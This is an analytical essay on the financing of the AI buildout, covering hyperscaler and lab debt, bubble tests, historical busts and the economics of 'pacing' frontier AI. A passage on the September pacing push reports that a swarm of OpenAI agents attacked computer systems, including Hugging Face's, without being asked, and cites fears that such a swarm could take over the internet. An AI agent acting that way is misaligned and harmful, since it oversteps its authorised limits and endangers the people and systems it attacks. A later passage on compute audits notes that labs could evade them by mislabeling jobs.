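Supplier funding currently looks moderate in the best-documented cases, since this year's investments by Google and Amazon could cover at most a quarter of Anthropic's minimum orders from either company. An analyst can subtract the supplier-funded part from the backlog and see whether enough remains. This misses guarantees such as Broadcom's, because no money changes hands unless something goes wrong. Before the filing, Augment's *Anthropic's S-1* observed that Anthropic's balance sheet would look quite different depending on how the company classified these arrangements.

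### Which news moves budgets

If present demand drives the spending, a company should raise its budget after unexpectedly strong sales. If forecasts drive it, the company should also raise its budget after an unexpected advance in AI, even when sales are exactly as planned. A researcher could estimate

change in budget = a + b × (sales surprise) + c × (capability surprise)

for each company and quarter. A large b and a c near zero would indicate demand, and a large c would indicate forecasts.

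Between January and September 2026, analysts raised their forecasts of the five hyperscalers' spending in 2026–27 by 66%, from $1.14 trillion to $1.89 trillion. But cloud sales and backlogs were growing quickly in those months while new models were improving, so either demand or forecasts of early AGI could explain the rise. A capability advance may also affect budgets indirectly, by raising sales a few months later, in which case c would understate its importance. Only five companies set these budgets, so one unusual quarter at Meta could change the result.

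Forecast-driven and demand-driven investment are easiest to tell apart when news about AGI forecasts is encouraging and news about demand is not, or the reverse. OpenAI's flat autumn could become such a period. If its suppliers and investors keep to their plans for 2027 while its sales stay below projections, they are probably relying on something other than present demand. If they cut back until sales recover, that would be evidence that revenue was driving their investment.

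### What tests for a bubble add

Wang and Chen's *Boom, Bubble, or Buildout?* proposes five kinds of evidence. Analysts would first measure how much of each company's business really depends on AI, then estimate the value of its future cash flows. Wang and Chen define residual exuberance as the logarithm of the share price minus the logarithm of that estimate. It is about 0.41 for a share priced at 150 with an estimated value of 100.

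The third kind of evidence is the shape of the price curve. Some statistical tests check for explosive growth, in which a rise in price tends to produce a still larger rise. Others fit curves that grow faster than exponentially, with swings that get closer together, a pattern some prices have shown before a crash. Wang and Chen would also measure hype through news coverage, search traffic and share sales, and use the formula above to check whether infrastructure spending can pay for itself. They would then grade each part of the industry as a buildout, a boom, a bubble risk or a fragile bubble.

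They conclude that AI is a real technological revolution "with localized bubble dynamics". They base this on existing evidence and set out the statistical study for others to carry out. The conclusion is sensible, but it doesn't show whether forecasts drive the investment, because a company can overpay for shares in a business with plenty of present demand or pay a fair price for a data center that depends wholly on future AI. The price tests have the same limit, since profits that grow explosively will also make share prices grow explosively.

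The payback test and one of Wang and Chen's hypotheses bear most directly on investment. The hypothesis is that the danger increases when companies justify their spending by expected sales to firms whose own revenue depends on more AI spending elsewhere. Wang and Chen's review dates from May, before Anthropic published its accounts. Those accounts weaken the case for calling Anthropic's revenue circular, but they don't show that its shares are fairly priced.

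### The cloud companies

Most of the spending by Amazon, Microsoft and Google through 2026 is probably demand-driven. Their cloud sales are growing fast, customers are waiting for capacity, and even old chips rent at high prices. 张 reports that Goldman thinks the three companies' current returns are almost certainly above its 15% target.

Both forecasts and demand drive the builders' plans for 2027. The builders need years of rapid growth to earn a normal return, and about a third of the orders may come from two labs. Goldman calculates that Microsoft's required revenue is 40% of its backlog, compared with 68% for Amazon and 78% for Alphabet. Microsoft therefore looks safest, although its backlog includes the large OpenAI order. Wang and Chen also raise the possibility that some cloud spending only protects a company's market position and adds little cash.

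Oracle and Meta are closer to the forecast-driven end. Oracle depends heavily on orders from OpenAI, whose revenue from customers covers about half its costs. Meta has no large cloud business through which to rent out spare chips. Its spending is growing much faster than its revenue, so it needs either much better advertising or more revenue from AI products that don't yet earn much.

### The labs

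Anthropic's customers pay for its present operations, but its research and its long-term compute contracts are largely forecast-driven. If AI stopped improving everywhere, no rival would have a better model to offer, and all the labs could cut most of their research. The research seems like an ordinary cost of keeping customers because they would soon leave for a rival with better models if Anthropic alone stopped, but that is only because the other labs also expect progress and are investing in it.

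Anthropic's share price depends even more clearly on future growth. PitchBook (2026) calculated that the May valuation of $965 billion required revenue of $345–450 billion in 2030, with 40–50% left after the direct cost of serving customers. Sacra estimates that annualized revenue was $80 billion at the end of October, so it would have to grow four- to sixfold. If the required revenue rises in proportion to the valuation, the $1.5 trillion valuation in the November share sale would require $540–700 billion. Investors can expect that much revenue without expecting AGI, but few of them can think that today's models will be enough to produce it.

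OpenAI's spending is more forecast-driven, because investors now have to cover about half of its costs. The Straits Times reports that it was raising money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion in November. Its growing business sales could make its spending more demand-driven within a year or two if its costs rose more slowly.

### Specialist data-center firms

At present rents, a neocloud such as CoreWeave can look very profitable. By Goldman's figures, a gigawatt of data-center capacity that costs $42 billion has depreciation and running costs of about $7.6 billion a year. An owner that borrowed the whole amount at 10% would also pay $4.2 billion a year in interest, so it would need $11.8 billion in annual revenue to break even. Morgan Stanley assumes rental revenue of almost twice that. If rents halved, the borrower would lose money, while a cloud company that could go without a return for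 a few years could survive a fall of two-thirds.

This makes neoclouds the most dependent on continued growth in AI spending, although there is less public evidence about them than about the other two groups. In October 2026 CoreWeave's shares fell sharply and the price of insuring its debt rose. Ma quotes the strategist Dan Greenhaus, who called CoreWeave's unsecured debt "the riskier of the riskier AI buildout play" but did not see its troubles as a sign that the whole boom was ending. CoreWeave's chief executive, Mike Intrator, told employees that its backlog was more than enough to support its debts. Jensen Huang, chief executive of Nvidia, which owns shares in CoreWeave, also defended the company.

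Intrator may be right about the size of the backlog. A lender would also want to know how much of it would remain if every lab had to pay for computing capacity from its own revenue.

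## What happens if the expectations fail?

If investors stop believing that AI will earn enough, the feedback loop can run backward. Capital costs more, companies cancel orders, compute grows more slowly, and AI improves more slowly. Slower progress then gives investors another reason to doubt. The delays in the table are rough estimates.

| Step | Likely delay | What sets the delay |
|---|---|---|
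| A disappointment lowers share and bond prices | Hours to days | Traders react at once |
| Capital costs more | Days for new borrowing, years for existing fixed-rate debt | When borrowers need new money |
| Companies cancel orders | One to four quarters | Budget reviews and contract terms |
| Compute grows more slowly | Three months to two years | Chips and buildings already on the way |
| AI improves more slowly | Months to years | Research that still runs on existing chips |
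| Confidence falls further | After the next few models | When outsiders notice the slowdown |

The fast steps are mostly financial, and they can reinforce each other before AI progress changes. Stefan Hepp, who teaches at the University of Chicago's Booth business school, describes this process in a working paper, *The AI Infrastructure Debt Complex* (2026). Long contracts support a company's valuation, which supports its borrowing, which pays for more infrastructure. If investors start to doubt that the contracts will last, the valuation, borrowing and infrastructure spending shrink together.

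Suppose a company can borrow up to 60% of the value of its chips, and it borrows $6 billion against chips worth $10 billion. If the price of used chips falls 30%, the limit drops to $4.2 billion, and the company has to find $1.8 billion quickly. It may cancel orders or sell chips, and selling chips pushes prices down further.

The technical steps take much longer than the financial ones. Labs will have trained most of the models they release in the year after a crash on chips they ordered before it, so AI could keep improving quickly while its financing collapses. Good new models might even restore investors' confidence before chip orders had fallen far.

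### What could set it off

Bengio and colleagues consider it plausible that AI progress will slow or plateau by 2030, for example because developers run short of data or energy. If that happened, forecasters would expect AGI later, and investments that depend on new capabilities would lose their purpose. There was no sign of a stall by December 2026.

AI might also improve as expected but earn its developers very little. The IMF's April 2026 *World Economic Outlook* warns that stronger competition could lower markups and cause investment to fall even if AI raises productivity. Suppose a lab charges $100 for work that costs it $50 in compute, and a free rival forces the price down to $60. Customers save 40%, but the lab's profit falls by 80%. In July 2026 a Chinese laboratory released a free model that came close to the leading American systems, as Hepp notes in Chicago Booth's *How Worried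 Should We Be About AI Debt?* If competition reduced profits in this way, investors could stop funding the labs even as AGI forecasts moved earlier.

Finally, credit might tighten for reasons largely unrelated to AI. By October 2026 the Iran war and higher oil prices had pushed bond yields to their highest in more than 20 years, and the Federal Reserve was raising interest rates, according to Ma. AI may have added to the pressure. CFR's *Could the AI Debt Problem Create the Next Financial Crisis?* discusses Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent's claim that AI companies' bond sales helped cause a bond-market sell-off.

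Higher interest rates alone would not make a working data center unprofitable at present rents. With Goldman's cost figures and Morgan Stanley's assumed rents, an owner who borrowed the full cost at 10% could survive a 48% fall in rents. Econbrowser's *Insurance for AI Hyperscaler Debt, et al* (2026) reports that a CoreWeave bond yielded 15% in October. At that rate, the owner could survive a fall of only 39% and would find it harder to borrow for the next site.

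| Trigger | AGI forecasts | Who cuts spending first | What could revive it |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI stops improving | Move later | Labs and the builders that depend on them | A research breakthrough |
| AI improves but earns little | Stay the same or move earlier | Labs with no other business | Less competition, or public money |
| Credit tightens | Stay the same | Builders with heavy debts | Lower interest rates |

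A credit squeeze is probably the easiest to reverse, and a one-time loss of compute would set the labs back only a few months.

### What would limit the fall

Installed chips keep working, even if their owner goes bankrupt. How much this helps depends on how long the chips last. Suppose a company has 300 units of compute, normally buys 180 more each year, and loses the same fraction of its chips to wear every year.

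| Life of the chips | Growth with normal orders | Growth if orders halve | Growth if orders stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 years | 43% | 13% | −17% |
| 4 years | 35% | 5% | −25% |
| 3 years | 27% | −3% | −33% |

A company can halve its chip orders and still increase its total compute, provided its chips last at least four years. If it stopped ordering altogether, its compute would fall sharply even with chips that last six years. Owners could reduce the decline by keeping old chips longer. Companies often retire chips because better ones have arrived, and fewer would do so in a slump.

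Cheaper compute would also attract new users, such as universities, startups and ordinary businesses that had put off work they couldn't afford. If rents halved and customers used 50% more hours, an owner with enough idle chips would lose a quarter of its revenue instead of half. But a lab that had promised to pay the old price until 2033 might pay twice as much as a new rival.

The same contracts protect the builders as long as the labs can pay. But part of CoreWeave's $104 billion backlog depends on the company having the capacity and delivering the service, according to EconoTimes' *CoreWeave Shares Fall 25% While Credit Swaps Top 1,000 Basis Points* (2026). A builder that cannot borrow enough to finish a data center cannot collect rent on it. CoreWeave also has to pay its running costs out of the backlog revenue before it repays lenders.

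Cash-rich firms could buy distressed data centers cheaply and keep them running. They would have to move fast, because a chip with a six-year life would lose about a sixth of it if legal disputes left it idle for a year. The likely buyers also have less spare cash than they once did, since Amazon, Alphabet and Meta all had negative free cash flow in the third quarter. But they can still raise money. Ma (2026) reports in *An AI slowdown that takes some air out of the exuberance* that, in the last week of October, Microsoft sold $25 billion of bonds and Meta announced plans to raise $95 billion by selling shares.

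Suppliers may also provide support. In September 2025 Nvidia agreed to a $6.3 billion deal to buy any CoreWeave capacity left unsold through early 2032, according to Chicago Booth. Hepp compares suppliers that offer this kind of support to the companies that insured bonds before the 2008 crisis, because a chip maker's guarantee is weakest when demand for chips collapses. If several labs defaulted together, lenders would also be trying to sell used chips all at once.

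### Three earlier busts

Britain's railway mania, the telecom boom of the late 1990s, and the AI funding collapses of the 1970s and 1980s all followed bold forecasts about a technology.

| Episode | What people expected | What they built | Who lost | Did the technology slow? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Railway mania, 1840s | High, safe dividends from new lines | The network grew from about 2,000 miles in 1844 to 6,000 in 1850 | Shareholders, as railway shares fell by about two-thirds from 1845 to 1850 | Building slowed, but passenger numbers more than doubled |
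| Telecom bust, after 2000 | Internet traffic doubling every 100 days | Tens of millions of miles of fiber, with less than 5% in use by 2002 | Shareholders lost about $2 trillion, and lenders and some 500,000 workers also lost | Traffic kept roughly doubling every year |
| AI funding collapses, 1970s and 1980s | Machines able to do any human work by 1985 | University programs, then expert systems and specialized computers | Researchers, specialist firms and their backers | Some research lines stopped, others continued |

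Railway investors had often paid only a deposit on their shares and owed the rest in installments. When share prices fell in 1845, the companies kept demanding those payments. Construction spending peaked only in 1847, two years after share prices did, at about 7% of Britain's national income. Promoters never built about a third of the lines Parliament had approved, but investors in the rest had to keep paying. Compute commitments could similarly keep new data centers opening well after investors have lost faith in them.

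In the telecom boom, demand for the internet was real, but the forecasts were far too high. Companies built for traffic that would double roughly every 100 days, or grow about 12.5-fold a year, when it was doubling about once a year. Global Crossing, which had spent billions on undersea cables, went bankrupt in 2002, and an investor later bought 61.5% of the reorganized company for $250 million. The cables kept carrying traffic, and cheap capacity helped new internet businesses grow.

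The earlier AI collapses resemble the present in one important way, which is that they followed forecasts about AI itself. In 1965 Herbert Simon, one of the field's founders, predicted that machines would be able to do any work a person could within 20 years. In 1973 a critical review by the mathematician James Lighthill led the British government to end most of its support for AI research. American military funders also became stricter. Money returned in the 1980s for expert systems, programs that applied rules collected from human specialists. By 1985 companies were spending more than $1 billion a year on AI. Starting in 1987, ordinary workstations displaced the specialized computers that ran many of these programs. The market for those computers had been worth about half a billion dollars.

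AI recovered from earlier funding collapses partly because computers kept improving without it. Offices and households were buying the chips, so those collapses barely affected chip makers. Today AI developers and their cloud suppliers are among the biggest buyers of advanced chips, and a slump in AI would reduce the money available to develop better ones. Much railway and fiber equipment could also sit unused for ten years until demand caught up, but the servers in today's data centers will be nearly worthless after that long.

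In *Financing the AI boom*, Aldasoro, Doerr and Rees compare the wider damage from several past investment booms. On average, economic growth was more than a percentage point lower in the year after a boom ended than during the boom. The biggest drop followed the dot-com boom, even though it was fairly small as a share of GDP. Using data up to mid-2025, they judged the AI boom to be about half as large as the dot-com boom. Hyperscalers have since roughly doubled their annual spending, so the AI boom's smaller size in that comparison is less reassuring than it was.

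### The market stress of autumn 2026

The strain showed in the price of default insurance. Insuring Oracle's debt for five years cost a record 2.88% a year in October, while the rate was 4.24% for the technology investor SoftBank and more than 10% for CoreWeave, according to Reuters figures in KSL's *Cost of AI default insurance spikes as data centre confidence wobbles*. Prices for Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Nvidia also hit records, at much lower levels. CoreWeave's shares fell 15% on October 14 and 25% over the week.

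Econbrowser quotes an estimate that CoreWeave had more than a 60% chance of defaulting within five years. Such estimates are calculated from the price of insurance against default. If lenders would recover 40 cents on the dollar, a default costs the insurer 60 cents for each dollar insured. An insurer charging 10% a year would then break even if the risk of default were about 17% a year, or about 60% over five years. The same method gives about 22% for Oracle. Both figures probably overstate the risk, because insurers charge extra for bearing it.

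The stress soon reached companies trying to raise money. 凤凰网's *IMF推演AI繁荣三种结局* (2026) reports that two Australian data-center firms suspended plans to sell shares. According to Ma, Alphabet's shares fell about 12% on October 29, their worst day on record.

Chinese shares had been falling for longer. Three technology-heavy indexes lost $1.7 trillion between the end of June and November 22, according to Bloomberg data in الاقتصادية's *أسهم الذكاء الاصطناعي الصينية تخسر 1.7 تريليون دولار مع انحسار طفرة عالمية* (2026). The article attributes the losses to excessive valuations, dependence on state support and tighter American export controls. The Shanghai Composite fell 1.1% on November 6 as AI shares fell around the world, according to International Business Times' *Shanghai Composite Falls 1.1% as Global AI Rout Hits China Tech* (2026).

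A week later, access to chips became the main worry. Jensen Huang, a prominent critic of strict limits on chip exports to China, resigned as Nvidia's chief executive on November 12. China Money Network's *China AI Stocks Slide as Nvidia Upheaval Revives US Chip Fears* (2026), citing a Reuters report, describes heavy selling the next day of shares in the Chinese AI developers Z.ai and MiniMax. Investors feared that Washington would restrict both chip exports and the renting of chips abroad. Meanwhile, Cambricon, a Chinese chip maker that could gain from such limits, was on track to rise 22% that week. Investors who were simply giving up on AI would have had little reason to buy its shares.

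Changed expectations about AGI seem to have played little part in this. Reuters attributes the credit stress to doubts about how soon AI investments will become profitable and whether indebted companies can pay their interest. Expectations for AI progress were, if anything, rising. In November Anthropic warned of accelerating AI research and sold its shares above the announced price range.

It could still be hard to tell from prices whether investors have changed their minds about the distant future. In *China's AI Bubble Has Burst*, Faisal (2026) reports that Hong Kong's main technology index was down nearly 39% for the year on November 25. Analysts had cut their profit forecasts for companies in the index by only 2.5% since October. The periods differ, and the index includes businesses such as food delivery, but the cuts look too small to explain most of the fall. Investors were probably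 paying less for each dollar of expected profit. The reasons may have included higher interest rates, political risk or weaker hopes for AI in the 2030s, and the index alone doesn't show how much each mattered.

### How large could the losses be?

Hepp's stress test starts with roughly $1.07 trillion of debt. Chicago Booth lists about $520 billion of hyperscaler bonds, $250 billion of project and data-center finance, $200 billion of private credit, $60 billion of infrastructure and asset-backed securities, and $35 billion of loans secured on chips and other assets. Hepp then assumes, rather than forecasts, that investors sharply reassess the risk of this debt and that AI-linked shares lose $10–14 trillion.

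Lenders would lose $60–140 billion (6–13% of the debt on the list). If the hyperscalers repaid their bonds in full, the losses would be 11–26% of the remaining debt. The losses would fall first on private-credit funds, and through them on pension plans, endowments and insurers owned by private-equity firms. Banks mostly hold safer claims, so Hepp does not expect a repeat of 2008. Private loans rarely trade, so funds might recognize their losses over several years, as borrowers have trouble refinancing and projects fall behind schedule.

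The total is uncertain because the private-credit figure is Hepp's own estimate and nobody can reliably measure suppliers' guarantees. It also leaves out about $675 billion of leases that hyperscalers have signed but not yet begun. For AI progress, the loans that lenders refuse to make after a crash may matter more than the money they lost. Outside sources were due to provide more than half of the funding for hyperscalers' projects through 2028, so a lending freeze could remove far more than $140 billion.

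*The (A)iceberg beneath tech debt* (2026), by the insurer Allianz Trade, covers only the strongest borrowers, eight large American technology companies whose long-term debt rose 86% in the year to mid-2026. It uses models in which a company defaults if its assets become worth less than its debts. The test assumes that share prices fall 10%, their volatility rises by 10 percentage points and debt grows by half. Allianz estimates that this would add only about 0.2 percentage points to the companies' borrowing costs, and that counting their leases as debt would add about 0.1. But Allianz calls the test severe, even though the assumed fall in share prices is smaller than one Alphabet's shares suffered in a single day.

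The IMF's *Global Economy Shakes Off Tariff Shock Amid Tech-Driven Boom* (2026) describes an October 2025 scenario in which a moderate fall in AI shares, combined with tighter credit, reduced global growth by 0.4 percentage points. In the worst case in the IMF's October 2026 forecasts, AI or its profits fall far short of expectations, American investment drops, Asian exports suffer, share prices crash and the dollar weakens. Global growth in 2028 is then up to 1.3 percentage points lower, according to 凤凰网. If 2028 growth would otherwise have matched the 3.4% that the IMF forecasts for 2027, the full reduction would leave it at about 2.1%.

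The newer scenario assumes a crash instead of a moderate correction, so its larger number doesn't show that the danger tripled in a year. The IMF also gives no probability for that scenario. But Asia's exposure has clearly grown. South Korea's exports in September 2026 were more than 80% higher than a year earlier. Consumers are exposed too. The IMF (2025) observed that gains on technology shares were supporting household spending, much as they had in the late 1990s.

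### Could a mild slowdown prolong the boom?

Some analysts think the buildout would last longer if it slowed down. Ed Yardeni, a market strategist, argues that tighter financing, scarce electricity and political opposition are healthy constraints, because companies that struggle to raise money choose their projects more carefully. He expects the hyperscalers to keep their access to capital, while weaker companies may have to scale back. According to Ma, Oxford Economics says a slower buildout would also ease inflation and take some pressure off long-term interest rates.

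Suppose owners need yearly revenue equal to 40% of their capital. They start with capital of 250 and revenue of 100, so they break even.

| Capital grows each year by | Revenue grows each year by | Revenue needed after two years | Actual revenue | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 50% | 400 | 225 | 175 |
| 50% | 50% | 225 | 225 | 0 |
| 50% | 30% | 225 | 169 | 56 |

Slower building helps the owners even if it also slows their sales. In the last row, sales grow more slowly because the labs have less compute to improve their models, but the shortfall is still less than a third of what it would be if capital doubled every year.

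Keeping the slowdown mild would be difficult. Share prices already reflect expectations of years of rapid growth, and investors who see growth slowing may sell before revenue has caught up. Labs that have committed to buying compute also need their sales to keep rising to pay for it. However, Ma lists several scares that did not end the boom. After one of them, over the Chinese model DeepSeek in early 2025, share prices went on to reach new records.

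The IMF's main forecast assumes that the boom in AI demand will moderate, yet it still shows global growth rising from 3.1% in 2026 to 3.4% in 2027 (Kurtenbach, 2026, *IMF raises its forecast for world growth this year*). The spending projections that Ma cites for the five hyperscalers also level off, at about $1 trillion a year from 2027 to 2030. That would be a very long boom by past standards. But level spending would probably slow the growth of compute, so the boom could continue while adding less and less to the pace of AI progress.

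## Does the money already committed make it harder to slow frontier AI?

A slowdown can also be deliberate. Some developers and lawmakers want "pacing", meaning that frontier labs would improve their models more slowly so that safety work can keep up. Berkowitz (2026), in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, writes that most people see too much money at stake for the industry to just stop. That could mean companies keep going because of what they have already spent, because they still owe money under long contracts, or because investors and workers would lose out if growth slowed. Only the first of these is an error of reasoning.

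### Money spent and money owed

Suppose a company has spent $8 billion on a data center and needs another $2 billion to finish it. If it then learns that the finished building will be worth only $1 billion, it should stop. A manager who continues so that the $8 billion "won't be wasted" commits the sunk-cost fallacy, because that money is gone either way.

If the finished building were worth $3 billion, the company would be right to finish it, even though the whole project would lose $7 billion and nobody would start it today. Past spending can therefore make a project harder to stop even when everyone reasons well, because the company has less left to pay for the same result. Similarly, a lab that already owns its chips only has to pay to run them.

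Contract payments are different because they haven't been made yet. In the next example, a lab is deciding whether to pause its capability research for a year. If it continues, it expects accidents with its models to cost it $30 billion on average. A pause would remove that risk but send many of its customers to rivals. Amounts are in billions of dollars.

| Choice | Revenue | Compute bill | Expected accident losses | Result |
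|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carry on | 150 | 100 | 30 | 20 |
| Pause, with half the compute cancelled | 80 | 50 | 0 | 30 |
| Pause, with the whole bill still owed | 80 | 100 | 0 | −20 |

If the lab can cancel half its compute, the saving makes pausing the better choice. But if the contract requires it to pay the whole bill either way, that saving disappears and the lab does better by carrying on, even though its view of the danger is the same.

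How much these commitments matter depends on how much cash a lab has. At the end of September 2026, before its share sale, Anthropic had enough to cover about a year and a half of its compute commitments without any customer revenue, though not staff and other costs as well. A one-year pause would be expensive for Anthropic, but it could probably survive one. OpenAI is less able to absorb a pause, since its customers cover only about half its costs. Some contracts also let a lab leave early, as Anthropic's with SpaceXAI does.

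The example includes only the lab's own losses. Anthropic warns in its prospectus that even the insurance industry as a whole might not be able to cover a catastrophic AI incident, according to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction, the Pentagon*. A company can't lose more than it owns, so if it considers only its own losses, it will give too little weight to a very large disaster, even if it owes its suppliers nothing.

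A pause would also hurt people who owe no money. Chip makers would sell fewer chips, builders would employ fewer electricians, and lab employees would hold less valuable shares. These losses also lie in the future, so it is not a fallacy to count them, but they give some people a strong interest in speed. In September, Jensen Huang, who then ran Nvidia, argued against slowing down at the same San Francisco conference where Amodei called for it. Slashdot's *Anthropic Commits to Independent AI Evaluators, Wants Slower Development* (2026) quotes him as saying, "Run as fast as you can." Huang may well have believed this, but a slowdown would also have cost his company a great deal.

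### What the labs agreed to in September

Pressure for a slowdown had been building since the summer. In July, over 1,200 employees of leading labs asked the American government to help build the tools to slow AI development if that became necessary, according to *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026). *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (Axios, 2026) reported that people in the industry increasingly thought a slowdown might be needed but that no lab could risk slowing down alone. In early September, the lawmakers behind three state AI safety laws called on the labs to agree on a pacing framework immediately (New York State Assembly, 2026).

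On September 12, Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that the industry had to slow the growth of AI capabilities. One reason was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. The other was that a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack, including those of the AI company Hugging Face. Amodei feared that within six to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet. He thought even an extra year or two for safety research could greatly reduce the risk.

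Under his three-step plan, labs would give outside evaluators the same kind of access employees have, companies in democracies would agree on safety standards and limits on the speed of progress, and governments would then seek a global agreement. Leaders of three other labs endorsed the essay within hours.

| Leader | What he said about pacing | What he committed his company to |
|---|---|---|
| Dario Amodei, Anthropic | Capabilities must grow more slowly, but training need not halt | Evaluators with employee-like access |
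| Sam Altman, OpenAI | "We need to pace the frontier", which does not mean stopping | The same access for evaluators |
| Elon Musk, SpaceXAI | "Dario is right" | Nothing specific |
| Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind | The direction is correct, but the details need work | Nothing specific |

None of them promised a particular speed, date or cut in research. Evaluators would make such a promise easier to check, but a lab can let evaluators in and still go as fast as before. Altman did say that the shift toward safety would involve sacrifices worth making, according to Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Voices Support for 'Pacing' AI Development* (2026). Gibson's *AI leaders join call for a slowdown in new developments* (2026) reports that Altman also told staff OpenAI was considering slowing down, and that the company had just delayed its Astra model to strengthen safeguards.

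Slowing down also faced obstacles unrelated to money. Amodei wanted a narrow exemption from American antitrust law so that competitors could discuss safety without legal risk (Constantin, *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down*, 2026). Altman said OpenAI didn't need to wait for an exemption before working on safety (ABC News, *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety*, 2026). Amodei also thought democracies could slow down only by as much as their lead over China allowed. David Sacks, a former Trump official, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to start pacing themselves voluntarily, and said that if they didn't, their proposal was either a bid to capture the regulators or an election-season ploy.

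Anthropic did not take up that dare in its prospectus, filed six weeks after the essay. Mowshowitz reads the prospectus as committing the company to the evaluators and making any further pacing depend on the whole industry. He also thinks it plays down how much Anthropic would give up for safety. Shareholders could not easily forbid such a sacrifice because Anthropic, as a public benefit corporation, must balance their financial interests against those of other people it affects and its stated purpose of developing AI responsibly for humanity. The founders can also outvote them on most matters.

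Competition would discourage a lab from slowing alone even if it owed its suppliers nothing. Fixed payments make the problem worse because the lab still owes them after its customers leave. In the example above, the lab that owes its whole compute bill would accept a pause if its revenue stayed above $120 billion instead of falling to $80 billion. If all the labs paused together, customers would have no better model to switch to, and revenue might stay that high. A joint slowdown could therefore remove much of the difficulty the contracts create.

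### How investors reacted

Amodei published his essay on a Saturday. On Monday, September 14, Nvidia closed down 3.3%, the chip-equipment maker ASML fell 6% and SoftBank, a large investor in OpenAI, fell 13%, according to The News International's *AI stocks plunge worldwide as industry leaders call for development slowdown* (2026). But some of the biggest buyers of chips gained. Alphabet was up almost 2% that morning, Microsoft 1.6% and Meta 1.4%, while Amazon was down 1.6% (Roytburg, *Wall Street's AI doomsday trade is here*, 2026).

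Gil Luria, an analyst at the investment firm D.A. Davidson, told Roytburg that a slowdown would hurt the sellers of infrastructure far more than the cloud companies. If AI progress slowed, Microsoft, Amazon and Google could stop adding data centers and keep collecting revenue from the ones they had. Amazon's cash flow surged when it similarly cut back on building warehouses after the pandemic. The labs' contracts would also help the cloud companies, since Anthropic would still have to make its minimum payments to Google and Amazon, at least while it could afford them.

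The prices are only weak evidence for Luria's view. Oil had risen above $108 a barrel that day, the ten-year Treasury yield had touched 5%, and traders increasingly expected the Federal Reserve to raise interest rates. These pressures can explain a general fall more easily than a rise in Alphabet alongside a fall in Nvidia. Luria also doubted that the slowdown was real, because no lab had announced a halt to training. If traders agreed with him, the falls reflected only a small chance of a slowdown, and a binding agreement would have moved prices much more.

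Dan Ives, another technology analyst, expected spending to hold up because Meta and others would use the time to catch up with OpenAI and Anthropic. That would help chip makers but defeat much of the purpose of pacing.

### Moving compute from research to customers

The strongest reply to the worry about wasted capital is that a lab could pace its capability research without leaving chips idle, by using them to serve customers instead. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) gives an example in which pacing cuts capability research from 66% of a lab's compute to 20% and raises the share serving customers from 19% to 51%.

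Suppose such a lab pays $40 billion a year for compute. Without pacing, it uses $7.6 billion of that compute to serve customers. In early 2026, Anthropic used about 19 cents of compute per dollar of revenue. At that rate, the $7.6 billion would bring in $40 billion in revenue. With pacing, the lab would have $20.4 billion of compute for customers.

| What happens | Compute sold to customers | Revenue |
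|---|---|---|
| No pacing | $7.6 billion | $40 billion |
| Pacing, and all the extra capacity sells at the old price | $20.4 billion | $107 billion |
| Pacing, and it sells only after prices halve | $20.4 billion | $54 billion |
| Pacing, and customers buy no more than before | $7.6 billion | $40 billion |

The lab could cut its prices by 63% and still earn as much as before, provided it sold all the extra capacity. Even if it sold none, it would be no worse off at first, because its compute bill and revenue would be unchanged. This kind of pacing therefore avoids the problem in the earlier example, where a pause cost the lab nearly half its revenue. But payments under many compute contracts rise over time. Anthropic's yearly payments are due to rise by about two-thirds after the first year, so steady revenue would not cover them for long.

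Compute sold to customers also can't be used for safety research, which is the purpose of the extra time. Dean and Larsen's lab cuts capability research's share of compute by 46 percentage points, moving 32 of those points to customers and 14 to everything else. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has suggested minimum shares of 70% for customers and 25% for safety research, which would leave at most 5% for capability research.

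A lab that put safety far ahead of customers would struggle to pay its suppliers. Gan models a rule under which a lab uses all its spare compute for safety research before resuming development. In the scenario, this lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 8%, but customers get nothing for two years and lose 13% of the value they would have received over five years. If safety research were more productive, 7.5 months could be enough, and customers would lose about 4% over the same five years. These numbers are illustrative, not measured, but losses of this kind are a reason a lab with large fixed payments might prefer a version of pacing that does less for safety.

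### How much slower, and who would check

Dean and Larsen's shift would cut research compute by 70%. If research speed rises with compute to the power of 0.45, the figure in Tadepalli's formula, research would slow by about 42%. But the lab would keep buying chips. If its total compute quadrupled every year, 20% of the new total would equal the original 66% after about ten months. Keeping research at 20% would therefore delay the lab's research compute by about ten months without slowing its growth after that. Slowing research for longer would require the lab to keep lowering the percentage or buy fewer chips.

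Outsiders would also need to know what the chips were doing. Dean and Larsen propose that every lab record all its computing jobs, label those that could improve capabilities, and publish the totals, perhaps every two weeks. An outside auditor would check them. Dean and Larsen warn that the basic version could not withstand determined cheating, because a lab might label capability research as something else or use undeclared compute. They think further measures could keep the error to about 6%.

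Even that could matter, because Kaplan disclosed that most Claude models of 2026 took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. With 6% of the chips Anthropic had at the end of 2025, a lab could complete 10^26 operations in about six weeks. But the lab would also have to hide the experiments needed to make the training run worthwhile, which use far more compute than the run itself.

### Would customers keep paying?

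The revenue in these examples depends on demand growing much larger even though the models improve slowly. Given the shortage of compute in 2026, some of the new capacity would probably sell quickly, at least at first.

In *Musk And Altman Back Amodei's AI Slowdown Call*, Scott (2026) argues that a slowdown would leave near-term revenue from existing models largely intact but undercut the growth priced into shares. This seems right for a company like Anthropic, whose share price depends heavily on future growth. It could pay its bills and still disappoint investors badly, and a lower share price would make it more expensive to raise money for later payments.

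Demand also depends on how a lab's models compare with the alternatives. Mowshowitz attributes Anthropic's weaker third-quarter growth largely to a decline in the quality of its models relative to others. This is plausible, though he also mentions claims that usage dips in the summer. If he is right, a lab that slows alone should expect to lose customers quickly. Labs that agree to slow together should lose far fewer, though some customers would still move to labs outside the agreement. The Chinese lab Z.ai raised $5 billion the weekend his essay came out.

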